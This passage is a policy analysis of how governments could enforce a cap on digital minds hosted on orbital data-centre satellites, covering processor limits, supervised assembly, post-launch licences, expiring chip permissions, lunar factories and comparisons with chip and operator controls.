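The Earth-observation satellite passes, which is the right result unless a mind needs very little computing. The communications satellite is harder to classify. It is at only half the limit, but 1,250 like it could host 10,000 minds on the central estimate. If lasers connect the satellites at 100 gigabits a second, as they could in a modern internet constellation, they form one cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Every satellite in the cluster would then need monitoring, even if the processors only directed internet traffic.

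The orbital data centre exceeds the limit about sixteenfold whatever it runs, so the limit cannot be used to tell an illegal data centre from a lawful one. If a company launched 5,000 of them and used ten to host minds above the cap, all 5,000 would be flagged, and 99.8% of those flags would be false. A state willing to do without orbital data centres could refuse them all without needing a theory of consciousness. Any other state would have to approve most of them and find another way to identify the ten.

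Measuring memory could improve the test. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed for measuring training capacity, but it may determine whether a mind fits on a satellite. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory, far too little for a 100-terabyte emulation. The processor limit is therefore much stricter than necessary for emulated people and rather loose for small programs that share most of their data. Inspectors can count memory chips as easily as processors, so a regulator could set limits on both.

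Any limit would also need to fall as software improved. If better programming cut the computing that a mind needs by a factor of ten, a satellite just under the limit could host ten times as many minds. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the limit immediately, but after 30 days the change needs approval from an executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China. Inspectors could apply a lower limit to existing clusters on the ground, but they could not bring back satellites launched under the old limit, which might keep working for several more years.

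### Supervised assembly and sealing

Besides visiting the finished satellite, inspectors could watch workers install the processors. They could also record the processors' serial numbers, seal the computer's enclosure and check the seals just before the satellite is closed inside the rocket's nose cone. This would give the regulator good evidence that the satellite on the rocket was the one it had approved. The FAA did not have such evidence for Beresheet.

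Supervising only a spacecraft's assembly could miss what is inside its parts. Inspectors who watched Israel Aerospace Industries assemble the lander would have missed the tardigrades, because the library arrived with the animals already inside. Satellite builders also buy finished modules from suppliers, so inspectors would need to check the most important parts at the factories that made them, or open and test a sample on arrival.

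Checking every satellite would be expensive if a company built thousands a year, so a regulator might choose some at random to inspect. If ten satellites in a fleet of 5,000 contained undeclared processors, inspectors would have to examine about 1,030 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. This calculation assumes the ten differ from the rest. Even taking apart all 5,000 would reveal nothing wrong if the owner planned to repurpose ten ordinary satellites after launch.

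Companies would worry about their trade secrets, and armed forces would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors watch them build military satellites. The MIRI proposal is also harder to apply in orbit. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips, at least at first, to verify what the chips are doing, but on a satellite that access ends before lift-off. A seal can show that nobody opened the enclosure on the ground, but it cannot stop or detect programs sent to the satellite by radio.

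The regulator could still use the records from supervised assembly to calculate an upper limit on how many minds each owner could run, and could revise it whenever scientists changed their estimate of what a mind requires.

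## What control remains after launch

The durability premise is that a satellite stays within the terms of its licence for as long as it works. Governments cannot ground a satellite once it is in orbit, but they keep some power over its owner, the rockets that would carry its replacements and the antennas that receive its data. Those powers should restrain a company that earns money on Earth and wants to launch again, but they would do much less to restrain an owner who had already launched enough spare hardware and needed no customers. The dependence premise, that all orbital compute must be launched from Earth, seems more reliable and will probably hold until somebody can make advanced chips elsewhere.

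### Powers that end at launch and powers that continue

The FAA's launch licence covers only the flight, which is soon over. Under the eCFR's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), the licensed launch of a reusable rocket ends once the rocket has released its payloads and any returning parts are safe on the ground. The United States has no general mission licence, so no other agency then takes over supervision of the computers. *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (Lindbergh, 2025) lists this gap among the problems Congress may want to address.

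The FAA keeps some power over the launch company. It can suspend or revoke a licence if the holder has not substantially complied with the rules, or to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). It can also impose fines of up to $100,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so one that lasted all year could cost $36.5 million. If each digital mind earned its owner $10,000 a year, as in the earlier example, ten satellites with 1,000 minds each would earn $100 million, and the owner could pay the fine and carry on. The FAA would also have to show that running the minds broke a launch rule, which is doubtful if it has no authority over what payloads do in orbit.

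Suspending a company's launch licence is a bigger threat than fining it. A licence lasts at most five years, about as long as a data-centre satellite, and the FAA can add conditions at any time to make the holder comply with launch law. If SpaceX hosted illegal minds on its own satellites, a suspension could stop every launch under that licence. But if the satellite belonged to a customer, a suspension would punish the launch company for something it may not have known about.

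The FCC's authority lasts longer. Trading Center reports that the Starmind licence runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that the first satellite is working in orbit. SpaceX needs separate approval for its ground stations. Under the Communications Act, the FCC can revoke a licence if the holder knowingly made false statements or wilfully broke the licence's terms, though it must first offer a hearing and carries the burden of proof.

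The registering state's jurisdiction lasts until the satellite burns up. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers*, a commentary from a technology policy site, notes a general assumption in the United States that rules for an activity on the ground also apply to the same activity in space, although many are hard to enforce there. Congress can remove doubt about whether a rule applies by explicitly extending it to space, as it did in 1990 when it extended US patent law to inventions used on space objects under American jurisdiction or control. It could extend an instance cap in the same way.

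Companies might avoid such a law by registering satellites in a more lenient country, which the Disruptive Competition Project wants Congress to prevent. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) suggests basing jurisdiction on where the operator is incorporated and does most of its business. An American company would then stay under an American cap wherever it registered its satellites, unless the company moved.

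In practice, a government enforces its jurisdiction by giving orders to people. A court can order a company's directors to shut down the processors and jail them if they refuse. Police can search a control room or seize an antenna. Forethought describes ground stations and mission control as weak points in the security of an orbital data centre, because hackers can attack them without going to space. Officials with a warrant can also reach these sites without going to space.

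### Why cutting the radio does not stop the minds

If the FCC revoked Starmind's licence, the computers could keep working. Their radios are only a backup to their laser links, so revocation would leave the main connection in place. The FCC could disrupt them more by restricting Starlink's radio links to the ground, but those links also serve millions of internet customers.

A satellite that nobody can contact still generates electricity, so the programs in its memory can keep running. If those programs are digital minds, their experiences can continue too. Cutting the connection would ruin a business that sells the minds' work, but it would also remove the only means of shutting the processors down or checking what is happening on board. If the cap exists to prevent suffering, a regulator should make the operator stop the programs before the connection is cut.

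International radio regulations require satellites to have equipment that stops their transmissions on command from the ground. No comparable rule exists for processors. A launch authority with the necessary legal power could require a separate circuit that cuts the processors' electricity on command, and could test it before the satellite left the factory.

Shutdown raises a problem that radio regulators do not have. If the minds matter morally, switching them off without saving them might amount to killing them, and bringing the satellite down would destroy them. An operator could therefore argue that a regulator who had failed to prevent the launch now had to let the minds run. The answer is probably to pause each mind, save its state and send a copy to the ground. Downloading everything in an AI1 satellite's memory would take about two days over the one-gigabit link considered earlier.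 The satellite would then no longer be breaking the cap, though somebody would still have to decide whether the saved minds should ever run again.

### Varda's capsule

The first capsule from Varda Space Industries, an American company that makes drugs in orbit, shows how awkward it is to settle permission after launch. The capsule was about three feet across, according to an FAA environmental document, and drew its power from an attached Rocket Lab spacecraft. It launched from California on 12 June 2023 and spent eight months in orbit. At launch, Varda had permission to send the capsule up but did not yet have the separate licence it needed to bring it back.

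Varda hoped to land in Utah on 5 or 7 September. The Air Force refused to let it use the landing range then because of the risks, and on 6 September the FAA rejected its re-entry licence application. Behind the Black's *Federal government continues to block the return of Varda’s commercial capsule* reports that the spacecraft could last up to a year in orbit. An FAA spokesperson complained that Varda had launched "without a reentry license" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2023). It had, but Varda later pointed out that the FAA had given it formal written permission to launch. Kelvin Coleman, the FAA's head of commercial space, confirmed to SpaceNews (2024) that the agency had let Varda launch "at risk" because the company had a tight schedule.

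The FAA granted the licence on 14 February 2024, and the capsule landed safely a week later. The licence covered one re-entry, to the Utah range only, and required Varda to report any anomalies within three weeks.

In April the FAA announced that it would generally refuse to let a returning spacecraft launch until its operator had a re-entry licence. The FAA's *Launch of a Reentry Vehicle as a Payload* (2024) explains why. Such a spacecraft is built to survive re-entry, so it will almost certainly hit the ground. If it falls at random, nobody can clear the area or the airspace in advance. Once in orbit, it may lack the fuel or power to reach a different landing site, and it probably can't climb to a safe disposal orbit. The FAA therefore wants to examine the return while the operator can still change its plans.

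The FAA made this change under its existing rule that a payload must have all its other licences. It could use the same rule to enforce a permit for hosting digital minds. The 2024 policy itself does not cover data-centre satellites, because they are designed to burn up during re-entry.

Varda's case is also less worrying than an orbital data centre would be. Varda's drugs were worthless until they came down, and the company needed a reentry licence from the FAA to land them, so it had good reason to answer the agency's questions. The owner of a data centre receives its product as data and never has to bring the hardware back. A regulator that discovered illegal minds in orbit would therefore have no reentry licence to withhold, as the FAA did from Varda for eight months, and would have to make the owner stop something already under way.

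### Refusing to launch replacements

A government that can't reach a satellite can still refuse to launch the next one. How quickly this reduces the number of minds depends on how fast the processors fail:

share still working = (1 − yearly loss)^years

If 9% of processors fail each year, as Forethought assumes, half still work after a little over seven years. An operator hosting 100,000 illegal minds would still have 62,000 after five years. The number would take about 24 years to fall to 10,000, the tolerance used in earlier examples.

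Forethought's 9% comes from a ground cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, in which Meta recorded 419 failures in 54 days. If each failure had permanently disabled one processor, the yearly loss would have been about 17%, but the 9% seems to count only faults in the processors and their memory. The true rate of permanent loss in orbit could be lower still, because some faults disappear after a restart, or higher, because of radiation, and nobody has run enough of these chips there to know.

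| Yearly loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time until half remain | Time until a tenth remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 23 years | 76 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 7 years | 24 years |
| 17% | 39% | 16% | 4 years | 12 years |

These figures hold only if other parts of the satellite last as long as the processors. The solar panels probably would. Forethought expects cheap silicon cells to lose 8% of their output a year, so its design makes the panels about 50% larger than they initially need to be, and they still supply full rated power after five years. After ten years they would supply 66% of that power, but only 39% of the processors would still work.

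The number of minds may also fall more slowly than the number of processors. An operator that exceeded an instance cap and then lost half its processors could run every mind at half speed, if the remaining memory could hold them all. It would still exceed the cap by as much as before, although each mind would have half as much experience per year.

The refusal could end a commercial operator's business within about five years, even with most of its processors still running. Chips improve so quickly that a company stuck with its old satellites would soon be unable to match its competitors' prices. But somebody who valued the minds for their own sake wouldn't care that the hardware was out of date.

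### Orbits, spares and repairs

A satellite in low orbit can fall to Earth before its chips fail, because thin air slows it and it needs thrusters to stay up. According to NASA's orbital debris office, debris below 600 kilometres normally falls back within several years. From 800 kilometres it often takes centuries, and from above 1,000 kilometres a thousand years or more. Starlink's thrusters are rated for five years. If a similar satellite at 550 kilometres ran out of propellant, drag would bring it down and destroy any minds on board, even if its processors still worked. AI1's huge, light panels would probably make it fall faster than most debris.

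An evader could choose a higher orbit, but the radiation there is worse. Forethought estimates that a shielded chip at 800 kilometres would receive 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year. Within one or two years, it would reach the dose at which memory began to behave irregularly in Google's test. Thicker shielding would help. Forethought estimates that launching a 20-millimetre shell to protect chips worth about $9 million would cost about $200,000 at $500 per kilogram. At today's launch price, it would cost $600,000.

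A regulator could make a low orbit a condition of launch, so that drag would eventually bring the satellites down and end any illegal use. But the owner could load extra propellant to stay up longer, or climb to a higher orbit after launch if the thrusters were powerful enough.

Launching spare satellites at the start is a simpler way around a ban on replacements. At a 9% yearly loss, an evader would need to launch 26 satellites to have ten satellites' worth of processors still working after ten years. If switched-off processors did not age, 19 would be enough. The 26 satellites would weigh 55 to 104 tonnes, less than one Starship load. At about $7 million each for processors and launch, the 16 extra satellites would cost about $112 million. The evader would also need thrusters that lasted ten years, but the engineering exists, since communications satellites in high orbits commonly work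 for 15.

If a legislature announced that replacement launches would need a permit starting the following year, anyone who expected a refusal would try to launch spares before then. The legislature could avoid this by applying the rule immediately, or by counting all the processors an owner already had in orbit when deciding whether to let it launch more.

Repairs in orbit would make control harder if they became practical. Robots have already done simpler work. In 2020, a Northrop Grumman spacecraft docked with an ageing Intelsat satellite and took over its steering. New Atlas reports that Starmind's modular design will let SpaceX upgrade the hardware quickly, though this may only mean changing the design of later satellites. The startup Starcloud wants to build a large station with docking ports for new computing modules.

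If a robot could swap processors, an evader would need to launch much less. An Nvidia rack like the one Musk compares to AI1 holds 72 processors, so ten satellites would hold 720 and lose about 65 a year. The evader could replace those by launching less than one rack's worth of processors a year instead of two complete satellites. Reviewers would then have to look for boxes of circuit boards in other people's cargo rather than satellites with enormous panels.

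### Permissions that expire

A regulator could get results much faster if the licence were built into the processor. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a Center for a New American Security report, discusses AI chips that need a renewable operating licence. The chip holds a key that lets it recognise a genuine permission from the regulator. Each permission covers a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip stops or slows down until it receives another. If satellites used these chips, the regulator could stop or slow their computers by withholding new permissions, without having to send a shutdown command or find the owner.

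Declining to renew a satellite's permission stops illegal minds much faster than refusing replacements. Suppose a satellite hosts 1,000 illegal minds and its permission lasts 30 days. After the regulator decides not to renew it, the minds can have at most about 82 more years of experience in total. If the regulator could only refuse replacements, they could have about 10,600 years before the last processors failed, assuming the satellite stayed up.

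The mechanism is easier to protect from physical tampering in orbit. On the ground, the owner of a chip can open it, probe its circuits and try to extract the key or disable the check. Once the chip is in orbit, the owner has no more physical access to it than the regulator does, and would have to tamper with it before launch, when inspectors could be watching, or attack it by sending software. Inspectors could also test the mechanism in the factory by letting a permission run out and checking that the processors stop.

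A permission based on time needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. A permission based on the amount of computing avoids this, because the chip only has to count its own operations. But it would limit the minds' total experience rather than the number of copies, because an operator that slowed its minds to a tenth of normal speed could make a 30-day allowance last 300 days.

The chip still can't detect whether it is running a digital mind. To decide whether to renew a permission, the regulator would need evidence of what had been running. *When Satellites Think for Themselves* recommends remote attestation, in which hardware sends a signed record of the software it has loaded. An inspector could compare the record with a list of approved programs, but an approved program that can load others, as most cloud software can, might be used to run a mind undetected. *When Satellites Think for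 Themselves* also argues that governments must set limits before launch because nobody can easily update or override an AI system in orbit. For data centres, this is true of regulators but not of owners, who can update their satellites whenever they like. A permission that expires would give regulators a comparable power.

The risks are serious, particularly if the minds matter morally. A solar storm, a failed antenna or a regulator's mistake could stop thousands of lawful minds. The processor should save the minds' states before stopping them, and the regulator should allow a grace period, though a longer one also helps evaders. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could keep illegal minds running, and a government that held the key could threaten to stop every mind under its control. The system also works only on chips that contain it. A launch authority could refuse satellites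 with other chips, but a foreign launcher might accept them.

### Operators with and without business on Earth

Most companies would give in to legal pressure long before their processors failed. They have employees who don't want to go to prison, bank accounts that courts can freeze and customers who would leave if using the service became a crime. A company like SpaceX also needs regulators to approve its next launches. Governments may have more control over such a company after launch than at launch, because it has more to lose once it has paid for the launch.

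The opposite case is an operator who has paid for everything in advance and wants no income. This operator might be a billionaire who believes the minds have a right to exist, or a group of digital minds running their own satellite. Such a satellite would need little attention. SpaceX's Starlink satellites already make more than 300,000 collision-avoidance manoeuvres a year, or 35 to 40 each, without human pilots, though they depend on tracking data from the ground.

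| Power after launch | Company with staff and customers | Operator that needs neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and frozen accounts | Usually enough | Useful only if it has assets within reach |
| Refusing replacement launches | Ends its business within years | Weak if it has launched spares |
| Cutting off communications | Ends its income | Leaves the minds running |
| Arresting those responsible | Deters directors and engineers | Works only if somebody is within reach and can still control the satellite |
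| Refusing to renew a hardware permission | Stops the processors | Also stops the processors, if the security holds |

Prosecutors could offer the billionaire a shorter sentence in return for the satellite's control codes. The billionaire could resist that pressure by destroying the codes after launch, so that nobody could obey a court order to shut the minds down. The threat of prison might have prevented the launch, but once the codes were gone it could not change what happened on board. A government would then have to attack the satellite, rely on hardware permissions, or wait for the orbit to decay. A launch authority could guard against this by requiring the regulator to hold its own working shutdown codes before lift-off.

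### Factories on the Moon

All of these powers except the hardware permission weaken if satellites no longer come from Earth. Engineers have studied that possibility for decades. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), NASA's report on a 1980 summer study, describes a design for a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. A rocket would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Robots would lay a floor of basalt slabs, dig up soil, extract useful elements and make parts, using sunlight for power. Within a year the factory would produce its own mass in new equipment.

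The study estimated that 90% to 96% of the mass of each copy of the factory could come from lunar material. The rest, which it called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and would include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Each 100-tonne copy would therefore need 4 to 10 tonnes of imports.

The parts that the factories still needed from Earth would keep launch control useful for longer than it might appear. If one factory became two after a year and the number kept doubling annually, there would be 1,024 after ten years. The 1,023 copies would have needed about 4,100 to 10,200 tonnes of parts from Earth in total, while the world launched about 2,700 tonnes in 2025. States that controlled most launches could slow the factories' growth by limiting the supply of these parts, even though they would make up only a small share of the factories' mass.

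In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) propose starting with much less. Their first machines are crude and cannot copy themselves. People on Earth operate them remotely, and each generation of machines makes a larger share of the next generation's parts, until the industry can run itself. In their model, this takes about 20 years and 12 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon, and ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes from Earth and faster machines, the industry reaches 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 robots.

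On those numbers, a launch regulator that missed 41 tonnes could lose control of an industry nearly a thousand times heavier. Forty-one tonnes is less than a third of what one Starship should carry to low orbit, though delivering it to the Moon would take more launches. But no one has yet built the first generation of machines on the Moon, and the model is simple. Its 20-year result is very sensitive to how fast machines produce new machines.

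Elon Musk proposed a commercial use for the idea in February 2026, when he announced that SpaceX had acquired xAI. He wrote that factories on the Moon could build AI satellites and that an electromagnetic catapult could launch them into deep space, at a rate of 500 to 1,000 terawatts of computing a year. That is at least 5,000 times the 100 gigawatts a year that SpaceX hopes to launch from Earth. If each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, one year's production at the lower rate could host more than three trillion minds. The announcement contained no detailed design or budget, so it is better evidence of SpaceX's ambitions than of when dependence on Earth might end.

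American launch law would not cover satellites launched from the Moon. The federal statute defines a launch as placing a vehicle or payload in space "from Earth", so a company would not need an FAA launch licence. The Outer Space Treaty would still make a state responsible for the company, but Congress would need to create a new licence if it wanted the payloads checked.

### Chips as the last import

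Advanced processors would probably be the last satellite parts that still had to come from Earth. Frames, radiators and simple solar cells are heavy, and factories could make them from metals and silicon in lunar soil. Processors weigh little for their value and are very hard to make. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print their circuits. One of these machines weighs around 180 tonnes, more than the entire seed factory in NASA's design and over four times what Metzger and colleagues would send to the Moon in their most expensive case. A chip plant also needs many other machines, very pure chemicals and a steady supply of spare parts from specialist firms. Metzger and colleagues expect lunar workshops to make circuit boards and cases while still importing the chips.

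If factories on the Moon supplied everything in a satellite except the boards that hold its processors, launch control would mean searching for chips. Assuming the boards make up a tenth of a satellite's mass, those for ten satellites like AI1 would weigh about 2.1 tonnes, which one flight of India's medium-sized PSLV rocket could carry to low orbit. One Starship could lift the boards for about 700 satellites, enough for 700,000 minds on the central estimate. Limits on the number of launches, or on the total mass launched, would do little to restrict these shipments. Inspectors would have fewer kinds of object to look for, but each shipment would be easier to hide.

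States could also control the equipment for making chips, much as they already restrict exports of lithography machines. A 180-tonne machine is hard to launch secretly. But a lunar industry could use simpler tools to make worse chips. If those chips did only a hundredth as much work for the same power, an evader would need 1,000 satellites instead of ten. That would be a great obstacle to someone launching them from Earth, but a modest one to a lunar factory that doubled its output every year.

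Labour may matter more than lithography in deciding when dependence on Earth ends. Metzger and colleagues assume that human operators on Earth do much of the early work and that robots gradually replace them. A society with enough digital minds to need a cap would have many workers who could design the machines and control the robots. Its dependence on Earth could therefore end much sooner than the present state of lunar industry suggests, and the minds above the cap could help to end it.

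## Launch control compared with control of chips and operators

Besides controlling launches, a government could enforce an instance cap by restricting the supply of chips or by regulating the operator, the person or company that runs the minds. Fewer countries can make advanced chips than can launch them, and only an operator's records can show how many minds are running. Controls on chips and operators also cover computers on the ground, where nearly all computing still happens. Launch control adds a last chance for the state to inspect the hardware before it leaves the state's physical reach.

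### Four criteria for a point of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why governments can regulate chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy almost for free. They point to four properties:

- Detectability: large groups of chips need so much power and space that outsiders can find them.
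- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- Concentration of supply: very few companies can make them.

Sastry and colleagues were mainly concerned with the training of very large models. An instance cap limits how many programs run. They are less hopeful about controlling that number through hardware, because one copy of a model needs so few chips that nobody could find every copy. They do think hardware can reveal who has the capacity to run the most copies. Chip controls should therefore work better for enforcing a cap on millions of minds than for enforcing a ban on every unlicensed one.

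Large computing sites are easier to detect than small ones. Sastry and colleagues calculate that an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. At the earlier central estimate of about one mind per chip, a site with 20,000 minds would be hard to hide. But a server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts and could run eight minds in a basement. Rocket launches are easier to detect than either, but watching one doesn't reveal what the satellite will compute. Detectability varies most among operators, since officials can easily find a listed company but not a customer who rents computers under a false name.

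A chipmaker can refuse a buyer only before delivering the chips, and a launch company only before launch. Once the buyer has the chips, it can smuggle them abroad or rent them out. But a regulator can withdraw an operator's permission at any time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could cut off customers who break the rules, with regulators deciding when to do so because the companies profit from being lenient. This would not work on an operator that owns its computers, because it does not depend on a cloud company.

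Chips and satellites are easy to count, but the count gives only the maximum number of minds they could host. A regulator would also need a new reporting rule to obtain that count. President Biden ordered American companies in 2023 to report their largest computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Only the operator could report the actual number of minds. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) describes software that would assign jobs to satellites according to machine-readable legal rules, with lists of permitted operators and a log that shows any tampering. The paper's rules concern where data may travel, but a regulator could adapt the software to refuse new minds once an operator had reached its limit. This would work only if the operator installed the software honestly, and *When Satellites Think for Themselves* asks how anyone could verify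 compliance at a data centre that nobody can visit.

Chip supply is more concentrated than launch supply. According to figures Sastry and colleagues collected, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Both depended on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors. These figures are old, and Nvidia's share matters less in orbit because Google plans to fly chips it designed itself.

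SpaceX's 82% share of the mass launched in 2025 looks comparable to TSMC's share of the chip market. In either market, the remaining suppliers could easily supply an evader who needs ten satellites. But Samsung is based in South Korea, an American ally, while most non-SpaceX launches are Chinese or Russian. A coalition led by the United States could plausibly include every maker of the best chips outside China, but it could not include most of SpaceX's rivals.

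### Who must cooperate and who bears the burden

| | Chip supply | Launch | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | A few chipmaking countries, including China | About ten launching States | Every state where an operator could settle |
| What officials can observe | Sales and large data centres | Each satellite's processors, power and mass | Programs and number of minds, if the records are honest |
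| Lawful activity burdened | Most commercial AI | Orbital computing | Companies that run digital minds, or might |
| Hardware already sold or launched | Stays with the buyer, but inspectors may find it | Beyond physical reach | Still covered while the operator obeys |
| Minds on the ground | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

A state can regulate its own operators without anyone else's consent, which is a considerable advantage over the other two controls. But an operator can move to another country far more easily than a chip factory or a launch site can.

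A regulator who restricted AI chips to limit digital minds would mainly be restricting ordinary AI services. The AI industry does most of its work on AI chips in data centres, and Amazon's cloud business has estimated that about 90% of its machine-learning work consists of running models that are already trained. The control would not affect phones or cars, because Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

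Launch control burdens a much smaller industry, at least for now. Mondaq's *Not Just Science Fiction*, written before the FCC approved Starmind, counts four applications for orbital data centres, which together propose about 1.24 million satellites. If even a tenth of them flew, the burden could become large. Launch control also does not cover software. The Atlantic Council points out that states are responsible for the satellites they launch, but "space data is not launched".

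Hardware already sold is less of a problem on the ground than in orbit. Scher and colleagues would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspections are impossible on a satellite, which also has no electricity bill to monitor. Records and whistleblowers would still help, because the people who run the satellite are on Earth.

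### A firm that buys 10,000 chips

Suppose a firm has permission to run up to 2,000 digital minds and lawfully buys 10,000 H100 chips, mostly for ordinary AI services. At one mind per chip, it could host about 10,000 minds. It keeps 6,000 chips in a data centre and launches the other 4,000. It then runs 1,000 minds in the data centre and 4,000 in orbit, which is 3,000 more than it is allowed.

A chip regulator would have had no reason to stop the purchase, which was lawful. With an international chip registry, one of the measures Sastry and colleagues discuss, the regulator would have known that the firm could host five times its allowance. Limiting the firm to 2,000 chips would have guaranteed compliance but denied it four-fifths of the computing it wanted for lawful work. The regulator could at least have found the chips on the ground, because all 10,000 would draw about 13 megawatts, roughly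 as much as 10,000 American homes.

The launch authority would have had only one or two chances to act. The 4,000 chips draw about 5.1 megawatts, which would require 43 satellites with the average power of SpaceX's AI1 design. At SpaceX's claimed weight, those satellites would weigh about 90 tonnes. Elon Musk's target of 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, quoted in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, would reduce the total to about 51 tonnes. One Starship could lift either weight, though the satellites would need two flights if Starship carried the lighter loads in Forethought's slow scenario. Each satellite would carry about 93 chips, well over the 16-chip limit considered earlier, so the authority would know that it was approving satellites that could host digital minds.

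The authority could have refused all the satellites or approved them on the firm's word. It could also have limited the firm's chips in orbit to enough for its allowance of 2,000 minds. The firm could still have exceeded its allowance, but at least 3,000 of its 5,000 minds would have been on the ground, where police could reach them. This rule is less attractive for a company with no allowance, such as one that only analyses satellite images. Such a company could not launch any powerful computer unless the authority made an exception, perhaps for chips that stop working without renewed permission.

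The regulator of operators would deal with the breach itself, which an employee might report or an auditor might discover by finding 5,000 minds in the logs. A cooperative firm could return to its allowance of 2,000 by pausing 3,000 minds the same afternoon, wherever they were running. If the firm refused, police could seize the 6,000 chips on the ground, but the 4,000 minds in orbit would still be twice the allowance. If 9% of the chips failed each year, blocking the sale and launch of replacements would take a little over seven years to bring the number down to 2,000. If the launch authority had required chips that need a new permission every 30 days, the regulator could have stopped the ones in orbit within a month.

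Operator control is therefore the most precise of the three controls, and it is enough as long as the operator obeys. The requirements that the launch authority set before launch matter most when the operator disobeys.

### Arguments for refusing at launch

No one appears to have argued for refusing launches to protect digital minds, so the case for it must combine the six premises with what others say about controlling hardware.

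A government can refuse a launch without using force. The satellite stays in a warehouse, and its owner can appeal, change the design or use the processors on the ground. If the government allowed the launch and later found thousands of illegal minds on the satellite, it might consider jamming it, hacking it or shooting it down. A missile would destroy the minds that the cap was meant to protect and could scatter debris into the paths of other satellites.

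A regulator that refuses a launch also acts before any harm occurs. Sastry and colleagues would reserve controls on computing for harms too great for anyone to compensate for, and they note that governments often prefer to impose taxes, fines or other penalties after the event. The suffering of a mind that its owner has since deleted seems to be such a harm, because nobody remains to compensate. But their argument also depends on scale, so it supports controls on a fleet that could host a million minds much better than controls on a small satellite that could host one.

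The FAA already checks private payloads before launch, so Congress could add a ground for refusal without creating a new inspectorate. But the existing institutions are weaker than they look. Mondaq's article emphasises that no single regulator is responsible for orbital data centres, and Tokos wants the American agencies involved to form a joint task force. US policy is also moving towards less review, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended changes in how agencies assess the environmental effects of satellites, according to Georgetown Law's *Data Centers May Be Skyrocketing… Literally*.

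### A veto over access to orbit

Launch control would let a few governments, and perhaps SpaceX, decide who may compute in space. Sastry and colleagues describe a similar danger in requiring several parties to approve a large computing job before the chips start. This requirement could stop one reckless actor, but it would also let any party veto useful work. Tokos cites researchers who compare dependence on SpaceX to dependence on the chartered trading companies of the 17th century, which used gaps in regulation to dominate infrastructure and influence diplomacy.

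Countries without rockets have the most reason to object. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*, an essay on orbital computing and the Global South, criticizes the failure of any international body to ask whether humanity agrees to this use of a shared resource. To illustrate dependence, it cites the conflict between the United States and Iran, during which commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the American government. A country that relied on foreign rockets or foreign orbital computers could lose access just as suddenly, and a cap on digital minds would be a convenient pretext for cutting it off.

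Yet the essay also proposes a moratorium on large orbital data centres until countries agree on an inclusive framework, and this would have to work mainly by stopping launches. Its objection is therefore much more to who makes the decision than to restricting launches.

A multilateral body could answer part of this objection. It would publish the criteria for refusal, decide by majority with no vetoes, and give reasons that the applicant could challenge before independent judges. Countries without rockets would have votes. The launching States would probably resist giving up control over their own launch sites, but they might accept shared decisions more readily if the arrangement had an expiry date. Forethought's essay on improving the long-run future describes a precedent. The international satellite network Intelsat began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent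 ones after five years. Countries other than the United States joined partly because they knew the first terms were temporary.

A private launch company's veto needs a different remedy, because the company can ordinarily turn customers away for commercial reasons. A legislature could require any dominant launcher to carry every payload the regulator has approved, at published prices. SpaceX could not then use the cap against a competitor, but it could still give its own satellites the earliest flights unless the law also covered scheduling.

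### The freedom to use space

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty says that space shall be "free for exploration and use by all States without discrimination of any kind" and that its use should be "for the benefit and in the interest of all countries" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2026). If a group of states closed orbit to one kind of computer, that would seem to conflict with both principles.

The treaty gives this freedom to states, though, and Article VI requires private companies to have a state's authorization, which implies that a government may refuse its own company a licence. States also have no duty to launch another country's satellites. The United States has kept its commercial satellites off Chinese rockets since 1999, and no court has held that this breaks the treaty.

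The objection is stronger if the coalition tries to stop a non-member state from using its own rocket. That state has not agreed to any cap, and Article I protects its freedom to launch. The coalition could offer it money or technology, or refuse to trade with it, but sabotaging its rocket would be much harder to defend. The coalition could at least answer the charge of discrimination by applying the same published criteria to everyone, though it could hardly claim to do so if its members exempted their own military satellites.

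### The cost to harmless satellites

Any rule based on computing power would affect many satellites that never host a mind. Even a review that ends in approval is expensive, because processors lose value during the delay. The processors on each AI1 satellite would cost about $3.8 million, based on Forethought's figures. If they lose that value evenly over five years, a three-month delay costs about $190,000 per satellite, or $950 million for a fleet of 5,000.

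A regulator could avoid most of that cost by reviewing the design while the factory is being built, then spending only a day or two checking each finished satellite against the approved design. Small computers could be exempt. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from control and reviewing every threshold at least once a year, since a limit can become too strict as well as too loose. They also recommend judicial review, public reports and limits on what information regulators may demand. If the regulator published how many satellites it had delayed and how many breaches it had found, it would be easier to judge whether the burden was worthwhile.

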